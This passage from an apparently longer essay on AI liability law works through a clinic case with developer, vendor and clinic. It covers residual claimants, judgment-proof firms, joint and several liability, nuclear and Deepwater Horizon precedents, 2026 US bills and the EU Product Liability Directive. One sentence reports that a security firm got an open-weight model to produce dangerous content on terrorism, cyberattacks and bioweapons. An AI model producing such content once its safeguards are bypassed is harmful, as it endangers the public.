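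Faults in AI can also be easier to find and fix than faults in a building. Nobody learns how a building's cladding burns until there is a fire, but an assistant that gets a dose wrong in one clinic will probably do so in others, so there are many chances to notice, and the developer can correct the model for all of them at once. The Post Office wasted a similar advantage with Horizon. Sub-postmasters all over the country reported unexplained shortfalls, but the Post Office treated each as an isolated case, and many callers were told that nobody else had the problem. A vendor that treats every wrong dose as one clinician's mistake would miss the same kind of pattern.

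Horizon is the closer parallel in structure because a supplier ran the software, a company imposed it on its network, and users had to accept the result. A hospital has more power than a village sub-postmaster had, since it can hire lawyers and change vendors. But a small clinic on a vendor's standard terms may be closer to the sub-postmaster's position than to the hospital's.

The practice of naming a responsible person carries over to AI only in part. A clinic can name who must make sure that reviewers have enough time, and a developer can name who can stop a release. The TSB case suggests that a regulator can also hold a named manager responsible for getting assurance from a supplier. But TSB and its supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same banking group. A clinic that asks a large developer for its test results may get no answer, and a manager can't reasonably be blamed for failing to obtain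 what the developer has no duty to give.

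## Should one party bear all the remaining loss?

Lawmakers could require one company in an AI supply chain to pay for any loss nobody else covers. Economists call this company the residual claimant. In the clinic case, the patient might then collect the whole 1,000 from the vendor without proving whose mistake let the wrong dose through. That would help the patient a great deal, but whether it would also make another wrong dose less likely depends on how much the vendor can influence the care the developer and the clinic take.

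### The monitor and the budget breaker

In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the residual claimant is the monitor, who can also change the members' pay or replace them. Keeping whatever is left gives the monitor a reason not to slack. But that incentive would achieve little if the monitor couldn't see what the others were doing or had no power over them.

Holmström's solution also involves someone who gains or loses along with the result, so people often merge the two ideas. But his outsider, which economists call a budget breaker, only takes in or pays out money, so that the contributors' payments no longer have to add up to the loss. It doesn't need to watch anyone.

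In the clinic case, all three companies would pay 1,000 after an injury, and the outsider would keep the 2,000 left over after compensating the patient. Each company would then take the efficient ten units of care, lowering the probability of harm to 10 per cent. To make the deal acceptable, the outsider could pay the three companies a total of 200 in advance, the amount it expects to collect. Each company's expected cost, including care, would be 83.33, the same as if all three had kept a promise to be careful.

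Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that the outsider makes money when the team fails, so it has a reason to pay a member to fail. If the clinic secretly stops checking doses, the probability of harm doubles to 20 per cent and the outsider expects to collect another 200. The clinic expects to pay another 100 in damages but saves 50 on care, so it loses 50. Any bribe between 50 and 200 therefore leaves both the clinic and the outsider better off. The developer and the vendor each lose another 100 on average and may never find out why.

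Fines paid to the state break the budget in the same way, and a government is much less likely than an outsider to bribe a clinic to hurt patients, though an agency that kept the fines it collected would still be mildly tempted. It is harder to ensure that every company can pay the full loss and expects to have to.

A law that makes the vendor pay for everything does not by itself give the vendor any power over the developer or the clinic, and it leaves those two with nothing at stake.

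### The clinic case with one payer

If only the vendor bears the loss and can't influence the other parties, it takes ten units of care and they take none. The patient is no safer than when the three parties split the loss equally, and the total cost is 350 instead of 317. The result is the same when contracts push the whole loss onto the clinic.

The result changes if the vendor can observe the others' care and write it into their contracts. Ten units of care by the developer cost 50 and save the vendor 100 in expected damages, so the vendor would pay for them, and would pay for the clinic's care too. The total cost is then 250 plus the cost of monitoring.

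| Who bears the loss | Care by developer, vendor and clinic | Probability of harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 30% | 317 |
| Vendor, no influence | 0, 10, 0 | 30% | 350 |
| Vendor, monitors the clinic only | 0, 10, 10 | 20% | 300 + monitoring |
| Vendor, monitors both | 10, 10, 10 | 10% | 250 + monitoring |
| Everyone faces the full loss | 10, 10, 10 | 10% | 250 |

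Making the vendor the residual claimant is therefore better than splitting the loss equally among the three parties if monitoring both other parties costs less than about 67. If the vendor can monitor only the clinic, that limit falls to about 17. The vendor would pay up to 100 to monitor both, since it would otherwise bear 350 alone. If monitoring costs between 67 and 100, the vendor would pay for it even though splitting the loss equally would have cost less in total.

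Monitoring may cost less when companies share it. No vendor alone could justify spending 50,000 on an audit of the developer's training data to save 67. But if a thousand similar vendors rely on the same model and split the cost of one audit, each pays 50 and has 17 of the saving left to spend on monitoring its own clinic.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

So far, it has made no difference which company pays, because a unit of care has been equally effective whoever takes it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce accident costs at the lowest expense. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff put the test slightly differently, placing the loss on the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

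If the developer, the vendor and the clinic can't monitor one another, making the developer bear the whole loss is better than splitting it equally only if a unit of the developer's care is at least about 1.6 times as effective at preventing harm as a unit of the others'. The vendor and the clinic take no care when they bear none of the loss, and a smaller advantage doesn't make up for that.

| | Control over the wrong dose | Knowledge | Ability to pay |
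|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can filter the data and correct the model for every customer | Knows how it made the model, but little about each use | Often high, but low for some start-ups and volunteers |
| Deployer (the vendor) | Can add a dose check and change the screen | Knows the medical trade, but cannot inspect the training data | Often low |
| User (the clinic) | Can stop the one note in front of the clinician | Sees the patient, but not why the model makes errors | Often insured against injuries to patients |

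The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the developer should bear the remaining loss. It says developers of the most advanced models have exclusive control over design, training data and testing, while their contracts push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. The point about contracts is good, but "exclusive" is too strong for the clinic case, because the vendor could check doses against a drug reference without changing the model.

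The answer also depends on the error. If a model learned a wrong dose from bad data and repeats it in every product, its developer is the natural choice to bear the loss. But if the vendor's template drops a decimal point, the developer may have no way of knowing.

Calabresi also suggested that when nobody knows who can prevent an accident most cheaply, the loss should fall on the "best briber", the party that can most easily strike a deal with whoever can. This description suits the vendor, the only one of the three that already has contracts with both of the others. A large vendor could use those contracts to demand test results from the developer and adequate reviewing time from the clinic, but a small one that accepts the developer's standard terms can't make such demands.

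*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, would also put the loss on the deployer. It would hold anyone who deploys a model liable, including under criminal law, as though they had done what the model did. A company that runs its own model couldn't blame anyone else, and a company that runs another developer's model on its own hardware would be liable for it. But when Anthropic runs Claude on Google's machines, the post makes Anthropic responsible. The rule is less clear in the clinic case, because the developer runs the model and the vendor puts it to use.

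### Who can afford the loss?

Even the best-placed company has limited reason to take care if it can't pay for the whole loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company facing strict liability ignores any part of the loss that exceeds its assets.

Suppose the vendor is worth only 300. Each unit of care saves it 3, so it stops at three units. If the others take none, the probability of harm is 37 per cent and the total cost is 374.50. An injured patient collects 300 and bears the other 700. Even with free and perfect monitoring, the vendor would buy only three units of care from each of the others. The total cost would then be 323.50, still higher than if the three parties split the loss equally.

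Shavell found that negligence rules suffer less from this problem. If the law requires ten units of care and courts can see whether the vendor took them, the vendor can spend 50 and owe nothing. In this example, this is worthwhile for any vendor worth more than about 127, even if the developer and the clinic do nothing. But the patient then has to prove carelessness, which strict liability would not require.

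Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American companies by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. The exact figure is uncertain because a lot else changed in those years, but the tactic is easy to copy. A commenter on the forum post predicted that individuals would set up a company just to run an AI model, so that the company would absorb any liability.

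Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If an insurer must cover the full 1,000 and charges the vendor according to its care, the vendor takes ten units of care again. But if the insurer can't observe care and charges everyone the same, the insured vendor has no financial reason to take care. The insurer must therefore do the monitoring, and it may be better at this than a small vendor because it can inspect many companies and compare their claims.

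Texas provides some encouraging evidence. In the early 2000s, the state began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or show that they could pay for environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that about one in twenty producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Blowouts and water pollution then fell sharply. However, insurers have much less experience with AI than with oil wells, which have a long claims history.

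Under the AI LEAD Act, the US bill that counts data selection as part of a product's design, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The loss would therefore move to the developer only when the developer can pay. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's outline. The patient would then know where to send a claim, but the developer might still have no money in the country to pay it.

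### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear law has made one party bear the loss for more than sixty years. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was careless, and victims can't sue the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, most countries that follow these treaties cap its liability. A revision of the Paris Convention that took effect in 2022 raised the lowest cap a country may set to €700 million.

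The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of cover, which also protects suppliers and contractors. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor owners contribute, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limit.

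Fukushima was a much harder test. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, exclusively liable without a cap, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion per site. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over eighty times as much, and could do so only because the government created a fund to finance the payments and took control of the company. Victims benefited from not having to prove which company had been careless, but the public and other power companies had to help TEPCO pay.

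Unlimited liability didn't make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008, its own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but the company didn't build defences against one. One explanation is Shavell's argument that a company has no more to lose from the worst accidents than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. Thousands of people sued the reactor's suppliers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, but a Tokyo court rejected the claim in 2016 because the law made only the operator liable.

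Nuclear law is an awkward precedent for making AI developers pay, because it protects the company that designs the technology and puts the loss on the company that runs it. The reasoning was that an operator controls the site, holds a licence and can inspect what it buys. A small vendor of medical software has few of these advantages.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act makes a "responsible party" pay for the clean-up and for other people's losses without proof of fault. For an offshore well, this is generally the lease or permit holder, but several companies can qualify at once. In 2010, an offshore operator owed at most $75 million in damages on top of the clean-up, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. It had to show that it could pay between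 $35 million and $150 million.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP ran the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. BP accepted that it was a responsible party, waived the $75 million limit on its liability for damages and promised $20 billion for claims. People who had lost income could claim from BP without waiting for courts to decide which companies were at fault. In 2014, a judge assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. By 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including fines.

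The victims were fortunate that BP was rich. The financial security required by the Act would have covered only a tiny part of the loss, and a smaller oil company might have gone bankrupt within weeks.

BP also had the experts, money, and contracts with the other companies that the vendor in the clinic case lacks, but it still failed as a monitor. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that Halliburton had sent BP test data in March suggesting that the cement would be unstable. There was no sign that Halliburton had pointed out the problem or that BP had noticed it. BP had also agreed to indemnify its contractors for pollution from the well, and a court largely upheld those promises, which left the contractors with less to lose.

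Tanker spills in American waters fell steeply after 1990, but the Act also required tankers to have double hulls, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from its liability rules. Both precedents are much stronger evidence that naming a payer gets victims paid than that it prevents accidents.

### Four proposals from 2026

Four American proposals would make AI developers pay in more cases. None is law, and they differ in which harms they cover and whether the victim has to prove fault.

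| Proposal | Who would pay | Proof of fault? | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | No | Catastrophes |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | No | Harm caused by AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Yes | Hacking |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Apparently not | Models' unintended actions against third parties |

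The model bill comes closest to nuclear law. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that the bill would make developers strictly liable if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes $1 billion in property damage. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Deployers and users would be exempt from the new liability, and contracts that make them repay the developer would be void, so a developer could not pass the loss back to the vendor.

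One injured patient would get nothing from this bill. But the thresholds can apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so a dose error that killed 100 patients in different clinics might qualify. The bill also leaves negligence law in place, which still gives the vendor and the clinic some reason to take care. Its summary lists no insurance requirement, which is a serious omission if the harm could be more than any developer could pay for.

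Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The clinic's patient is a third party in the ordinary sense because they bought nothing from the developer. But the draft concerns AI agents, and an assistant that only drafts notes for a clinician to approve might not count as one. Still, for a victim whose case qualifies, the draft does the most to address Weil's complaint that nobody has to pay when everyone took reasonable care.

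Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose amending the main US hacking law. Under the terms reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment.

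The Hawley-Murphy bill therefore doesn't make one party bear all the remaining loss. If something like the Australian fitness-class case happened in America, the bill would help if the developer's safeguards were poor. But if the safeguards were reasonable and the man had no idea what his agent would do, the person who lost their place might still have nobody to sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

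The SAFE AI Act combines liability with monitoring. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the later draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The evaluators could see safety work that a vendor can't see. The civil penalties would break budget balance, because companies would pay them on top of victims' losses. But the evaluators would examine models, so somebody else would have to watch how a clinic reviews its notes. Most of the measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

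### What if anyone can download the model?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter it. These developers have no contract with the people who use the model and can't correct their copies or see how they use them. A developer like this would be the worst kind of residual claimant if it had to pay for everything, because it has no influence over anybody else.

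More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. As 葉 reports, the security company Mindgard got the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

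The developer controls the decision to publish and can test beforehand how easily someone could remove the safeguards. On that basis, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer liable for catastrophic harm from later versions of its AI model, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and only for five years after release. This is a sensible compromise for very dangerous models. Applying the same rule to every small model would probably stop many volunteers from publishing models for free, since they earn nothing from them to pay for damages or insurance. For ordinary harm, it makes more sense to hold liable whoever puts the model to use.

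### Would liability slow innovation?

At Hawley's hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The Fulcrum similarly describes a "light-touch" federal framework with a warning against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

Strict liability raises the price of AI products, and some would no longer be worth selling. Losing a product is an improvement if it causes more harm than it is worth to its customers. The objection to strict liability is stronger for products that also benefit people who don't pay for them. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does but earns only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. A subsidy for useful research would address this without leaving injured patients to bear the loss.

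Another option is to give developers immunity in exchange for independent audits and disclosure, which Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls the "carrot". In the clinic example, the developer would then bear none of the loss, so its care would depend entirely on what the auditors could see and require. Haykel also describes a "net", a fund that compensates victims without a finding of fault. A fund would pay the patient quickly, but it would make companies more careful only if their contributions depended on their safety records.

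Strict liability also discourages research into AI risks less than negligence does. A commenter on the forum post points out that under a negligence rule, a developer's own tests can become evidence against it if it releases the model anyway. This gives developers a reason not to run such tests. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for harm whether or not it tested for the risk, so it loses less by testing, although damaging results could still lead to fines or bad publicity.

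### What about careless users?

If the developer pays for every injury, a clinic could save time by approving notes unread. Under the federal framework that The Fulcrum describes, developers shouldn't be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. That position is persuasive when someone deliberately removes a safeguard, but less so when a tired clinician misses a wrong dose, because a developer can predict that some clinicians will miss such errors.

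One answer is to leave the user with part of the loss. If the developer bears 800 and the clinic 200, the developer takes eight units of care and the clinic takes two. The total is ten units however the loss is split, so the patient is no safer than when the developer bears everything, but this split lowers the total cost from 350 to 334.

The law can do better by making the developer pay the patient in full and letting the developer recover money from the clinic only when the clinic was careless. The developer then bears the whole loss if the clinic was careful, and the clinic can avoid paying only by being careful. This works only if a court can tell whether the clinician read the note.

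## Does joint and several liability keep every party careful?

Under joint and several liability, several companies are liable for the same loss, and the victim can collect all of it from whichever of them can pay. If the patient in the clinic case wins 1,000 against the developer, the vendor and the clinic, the patient can demand all of it from the clinic's insurer and leave the three companies to argue about their shares. This is very good for the patient, but whether it makes the companies more careful depends mostly on whether they must pay for every injury or only for injuries that result from carelessness.

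### From judgment to contribution

Suppose a court finds the three companies equally responsible. Under several liability, each owes the patient 333, and the patient has to collect from each one separately. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the patient loses the vendor's 333.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full 1,000 from the clinic. The clinic then claims contribution, which is the right to recover what it paid beyond its own share from the other liable parties, and gets 333 each from the developer and the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the clinic and the developer typically split its share, so each pays 500. The patient never receives more than 1,000 in total.

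Contribution hasn't always been available. In *Merryweather v Nixan*, an English case from 1799, two men had damaged a mill's machinery, and the mill's owner collected the whole £840 in damages from one of them. The court refused to make the other man pay half, because it would not help one wrongdoer recover money from another. Parliament changed the rule in 1935.

According to FindLaw, courts that allow contribution usually divide the loss equally or by fault. They also need a rule for settlements. If the patient settles with the clinic for 200, some courts subtract the 200, so the developer and the vendor still owe 800. Others subtract the clinic's full share of 333, so the developer and the vendor owe 667 and the patient loses 133 by settling for less than that share.

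The patient still has to prove that each defendant is liable. If the developer persuades the court that its filter would probably have missed the wrong dose anyway, joint and several liability doesn't apply to it. But the patient no longer has to prove how much each company contributed. That job passes to the clinic, which can recover up to 667 by showing what the other two did wrong. The clinic is also better placed than the patient to investigate, and its investigation might also help overseers, unless the companies settle in private.

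### Why the rule does not restore care by itself

If the companies are strictly liable and all of them can pay, each ends up paying 333 after contribution. Each therefore takes 3.33 units of care, as it would under several liability, and the total cost is again 317. The patient can choose whom to collect from, but the three payments still add up to the loss, so Holmström's theorem still applies.

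Abolishing contribution wouldn't help much. If the patient were equally likely to sue any of the three, each would still expect to pay a third of the loss. If the patient always sued the developer because it was the richest, the total cost would be 350, as with any single payer that can't influence the others.

Joint and several liability does lead the other parties to take more care than several liability when one company can't pay. Suppose the vendor has no assets and so has no financial reason to take care. Under joint and several liability, the developer and the clinic each bear half of the loss and take five units of care. The probability of harm is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, the care costs 2 × 5²/2 = 25, and the total cost is 325. Under several liability, they each bear only a third of the loss and take 3.33 units of care. The probability of harm rises to 33.3 per cent, the total cost rises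 to about 344, and an injured patient can't recover 333 of the loss.

If the clinic can't pay either, the developer bears the whole loss under joint and several liability and takes ten units of care by itself. Under several liability, the developer takes only 3.33 units, the probability of harm is 36.7 per cent, and the patient collects 333. Joint and several liability therefore keeps total care at ten units as long as one liable company can cover the loss. It also gives each company a reason to check whether its partners are insured, since it may have to pay their shares.

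But one company's bankruptcy can cause another. If the clinic has 400 and the vendor has nothing, several liability costs the clinic 333 and it survives. Joint and several liability would raise its share to 500, so the clinic would go bankrupt too and the developer would have to pay the remaining 600. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz analysed this domino effect in *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990) and found that neither rule always leads to better behaviour when companies may be judgment-proof, the problem Shavell described for a single company.

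### When only careless parties pay

A negligence rule changes the calculation much more than the choice between joint and several liability does. Suppose the law requires ten units of care from each party, courts can see how much care each took, and a party that meets the standard owes nothing.

A party that complies spends 50 on care. If the developer takes only x units while the other two comply, it is the only careless party and has to pay for the whole injury. The probability of harm is then 0.20 − 0.01x, so the developer expects to pay

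200 − 10x + x²/2

This is more than 150 for any x below ten, so the developer complies. It would comply even if it expected the other two to take no care, because falling short would then cost it at least about 128, far more than 50. The same is true of the vendor and the clinic, so all three take ten units of care and the total cost falls to the efficient 250.

This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which assumes that payments depend only on the joint result. Here they also depend on each party's own care, and they don't have to add up to the loss. When everyone has been careful, nobody pays, and the patient bears the remaining harm, which costs 100 on average.

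| Rule | Care by developer, vendor and clinic | Probability of harm | Total cost | Injured patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all can pay | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 30% | 317 | 1,000 |
| Strict, vendor can't pay, joint and several | 5, 0, 5 | 30% | 325 | 1,000 |
| Strict, vendor can't pay, several | 3.33, 0, 3.33 | 33% | 344 | 667 |
| Negligence, all can pay | 10, 10, 10 | 10% | 250 | 0 |
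| Negligence, vendor can't pay | 10, 0, 10 | 20% | 300 | 0 |

The last row is the worst for the patient, because the vendor was careless but has no money. The developer and the clinic could pay, but they were careful. Joint and several liability doesn't help, because it only lets a victim collect from parties who are liable.

William Landes and Richard Posner made the general argument in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) that if courts set the standard of care correctly, each party does best by meeting it, with or without a right of contribution. They therefore saw some sense in the old English rule against contribution, which gave the same incentives and spared the courts a second lawsuit. They also discussed accidents that only one party needs to prevent, where making everyone take precautions would be wasteful. In those cases, the law can let a party that has paid damages recover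 the whole sum from the one that could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

Kornhauser and Revesz also examined strict liability in *Sharing Damages among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989). In their main example, several companies dump waste at the same site, and the damage depends on the total. When all the companies can pay, a well-designed negligence rule leads them to dump the efficient amount, but strict liability generally doesn't, for the same reason as in the clinic example.

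These results depend on judges knowing how much care was right for a developer, a vendor and a clinic, and on the parties being able to prove what they did. The calculation also assumes that a party that falls slightly short must pay for the whole injury. If courts made it pay only for the extra harm its own lapse caused, a company that cut its care from ten units to nine while the others complied would expect to pay 50.50 instead of 50. Complying would still be cheaper, but a small chance of escaping blame would be enough to make the company cut its care.

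### What happened when American states limited the rule

Most American states have limited joint and several liability since the 1970s, many of them in the mid-1980s. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) compared changes in accidental death rates in states that did and didn't limit the rule, and found that deaths fell after states limited it. If the rule had made companies and professionals more careful, limiting it should have led to more accidents.

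*First Do No Harm?* (2008), by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and also found fewer complications of labour and fewer caesareans after states limited joint and several liability. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka that used hospital discharge data from 1994 to 2007 and found that such limits reduced preventable complications.

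A plausible explanation is that joint and several liability leads plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. A patient who can collect everything from a rich hospital has little reason to sue the doctor too, and the hospital may not bother to claim contribution from its own staff. Under several liability, the patient has to pursue everyone whose share is worth collecting, so a doctor who used to escape being sued now risks having to pay damages.

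Suppose we change the clinic example so that a unit of the clinic's care is twice as effective as a unit of anyone else's, because the clinic sees the patient. If the patient always collects from the developer and the developer never claims contribution, the developer takes ten units of care, the others take none, and the probability of harm is 30 per cent. If each company pays its own third of the damages, the clinic takes 6.67 units, the others take 3.33 each, and the probability falls to 20 per cent.

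The evidence isn't conclusive, because states often passed several changes to liability law at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. Carvell and colleagues also show in a theoretical model that the best rule depends on whether courts can observe care and how the parties' actions combine to cause harm. AI cases may also differ from the ones studied, since doctors and hospitals work in the same building, while a developer and a clinic may be on different continents. Even so, these studies give good reason to doubt that joint and several liability makes everyone careful. They also suggest that the right to contribution has to work in practice, because if nobody uses it, the less wealthy parties have nothing at stake.

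### The cost of dividing the bill

Contribution can also be expensive. Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, is the best-known example. Under a 1980 law, the government can make companies that sent waste to a site pay for the clean-up even if they were careful and the dumping was legal at the time. Courts generally apply joint and several liability when they can't tell how much of the harm each company's waste caused. The government often pursued a few large companies, which then sued dozens or hundreds of smaller ones for contribution.

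*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), by Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the research institute RAND, found that insurers had spent 88 per cent of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs rather than on cleaning up. For very large industrial companies the figure was 21 per cent. A later RAND study of 18 sites put the figure for private companies at about a third. These numbers come from the programme's early years, when much of the cleaning hadn't started. Joint and several liability was responsible for only part of the transaction costs, because many of the insurers' disputes were with their own customers over what old policies covered.

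In *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability* (2000), Howard Chang and Hilary Sigman studied Superfund lawsuits and found that the rule didn't discourage companies from settling and may have encouraged them. A company that refuses to settle may have to pay whatever the others haven't. This threat is stronger when the defendants are likely to win or lose together, as the developer, vendor and clinic might be if they all blamed the same wrong dose on bad luck.

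A dispute over one clinic's patient would involve three companies, not three hundred, so it would be much simpler than a Superfund case. But if the developer could claim contribution from every website that had published the wrong dose, the dispute would start to resemble a Superfund case. Suing a website for 0.4 would cost far more than the developer could recover.

### The European Product Liability Directive

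The European Union will soon apply joint and several liability to AI on a large scale. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product even if customers only use it online. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

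If a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable, and Article 12 requires that the victim be able to hold them jointly and severally liable. In the clinic case, the vendor makes the assistant and the developer makes a component of it, so the patient could collect full compensation from either one. A contract between them can't reduce what the patient receives, and national law can't cap it.

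Several other provisions bear on the clinic case:

- The vendor owes the patient the full amount even if the clinician was also careless, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability (Article 13).
- The developer escapes if the defect comes from the design of the vendor's product, for example a template that drops decimal points (Article 11).
- A developer that changes its model after the sale remains liable for defects the update introduces, as long as it controls the software.
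- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely.

The rules on evidence do some of what the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done, but only for claims about defective products, so they don't cover a clinic that merely uses the assistant. National negligence law determines the clinic's duty to the patient and whether the clinic shares liability with the two manufacturers.

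The Directive is close to strict liability, but the patient can recover only if the product was defective. That could be a problem because the Directive counts software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column was not a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor might argue that a wrong dose is also bad information. The patient could answer that the Directive expressly covers AI systems and that a note-writing assistant that gets doses wrong isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The patient's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

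Financial loss alone does not support a claim under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) observes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A clinic whose AI purchasing agent orders the wrong medicine would get nothing, and the Directive compensates only natural persons in any case.

### The exception for small software makers

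A manufacturer that has paid the victim can normally recover money from the others who are liable. Under Article 12, however, it can't recover anything from the maker of a software component in its product if the maker was a small enterprise when it first sold the component and the two companies agreed to waive the claim. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The victim can still sue the small company directly.

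This exception protects only small suppliers. Suppose a start-up with ten employees sells a drug dictionary to a large vendor. The start-up can ask the vendor to waive any claim against it, and the vendor may agree to get the dictionary. But in the clinic case, the vendor is the small company and its supplier is a large developer, so the exception doesn't protect the vendor. The Directive doesn't specify whether a large developer may demand the same waiver, and otherwise leaves claims between companies to national law. If national law allows the waiver, a vendor that depends on the developer could bear the whole loss.

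A waiver, like the indemnity in the earlier contract example, shifts the checking to the company that still bears the loss, which here is the vendor. This works reasonably well for a dictionary, which the vendor can read, but not for a model it can't inspect.

### How far along are the member states?

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished preparing by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

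Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is likely to be late. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

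A patient in a country that has missed the deadline for implementing the Directive can't simply rely on it in a claim against a company, because an EU directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private parties. The patient would have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible, or perhaps sue the government for the delay. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so an assistant on sale since the summer stays under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies it.

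Some differences between countries will remain. Normally, a company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. A Finnish patient could therefore recover damages even for a defect that no developer could have found, which is close to the kind of case that troubled Matthias.

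### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes a different approach and is less clearly worded. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about its product, and strictly liable for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

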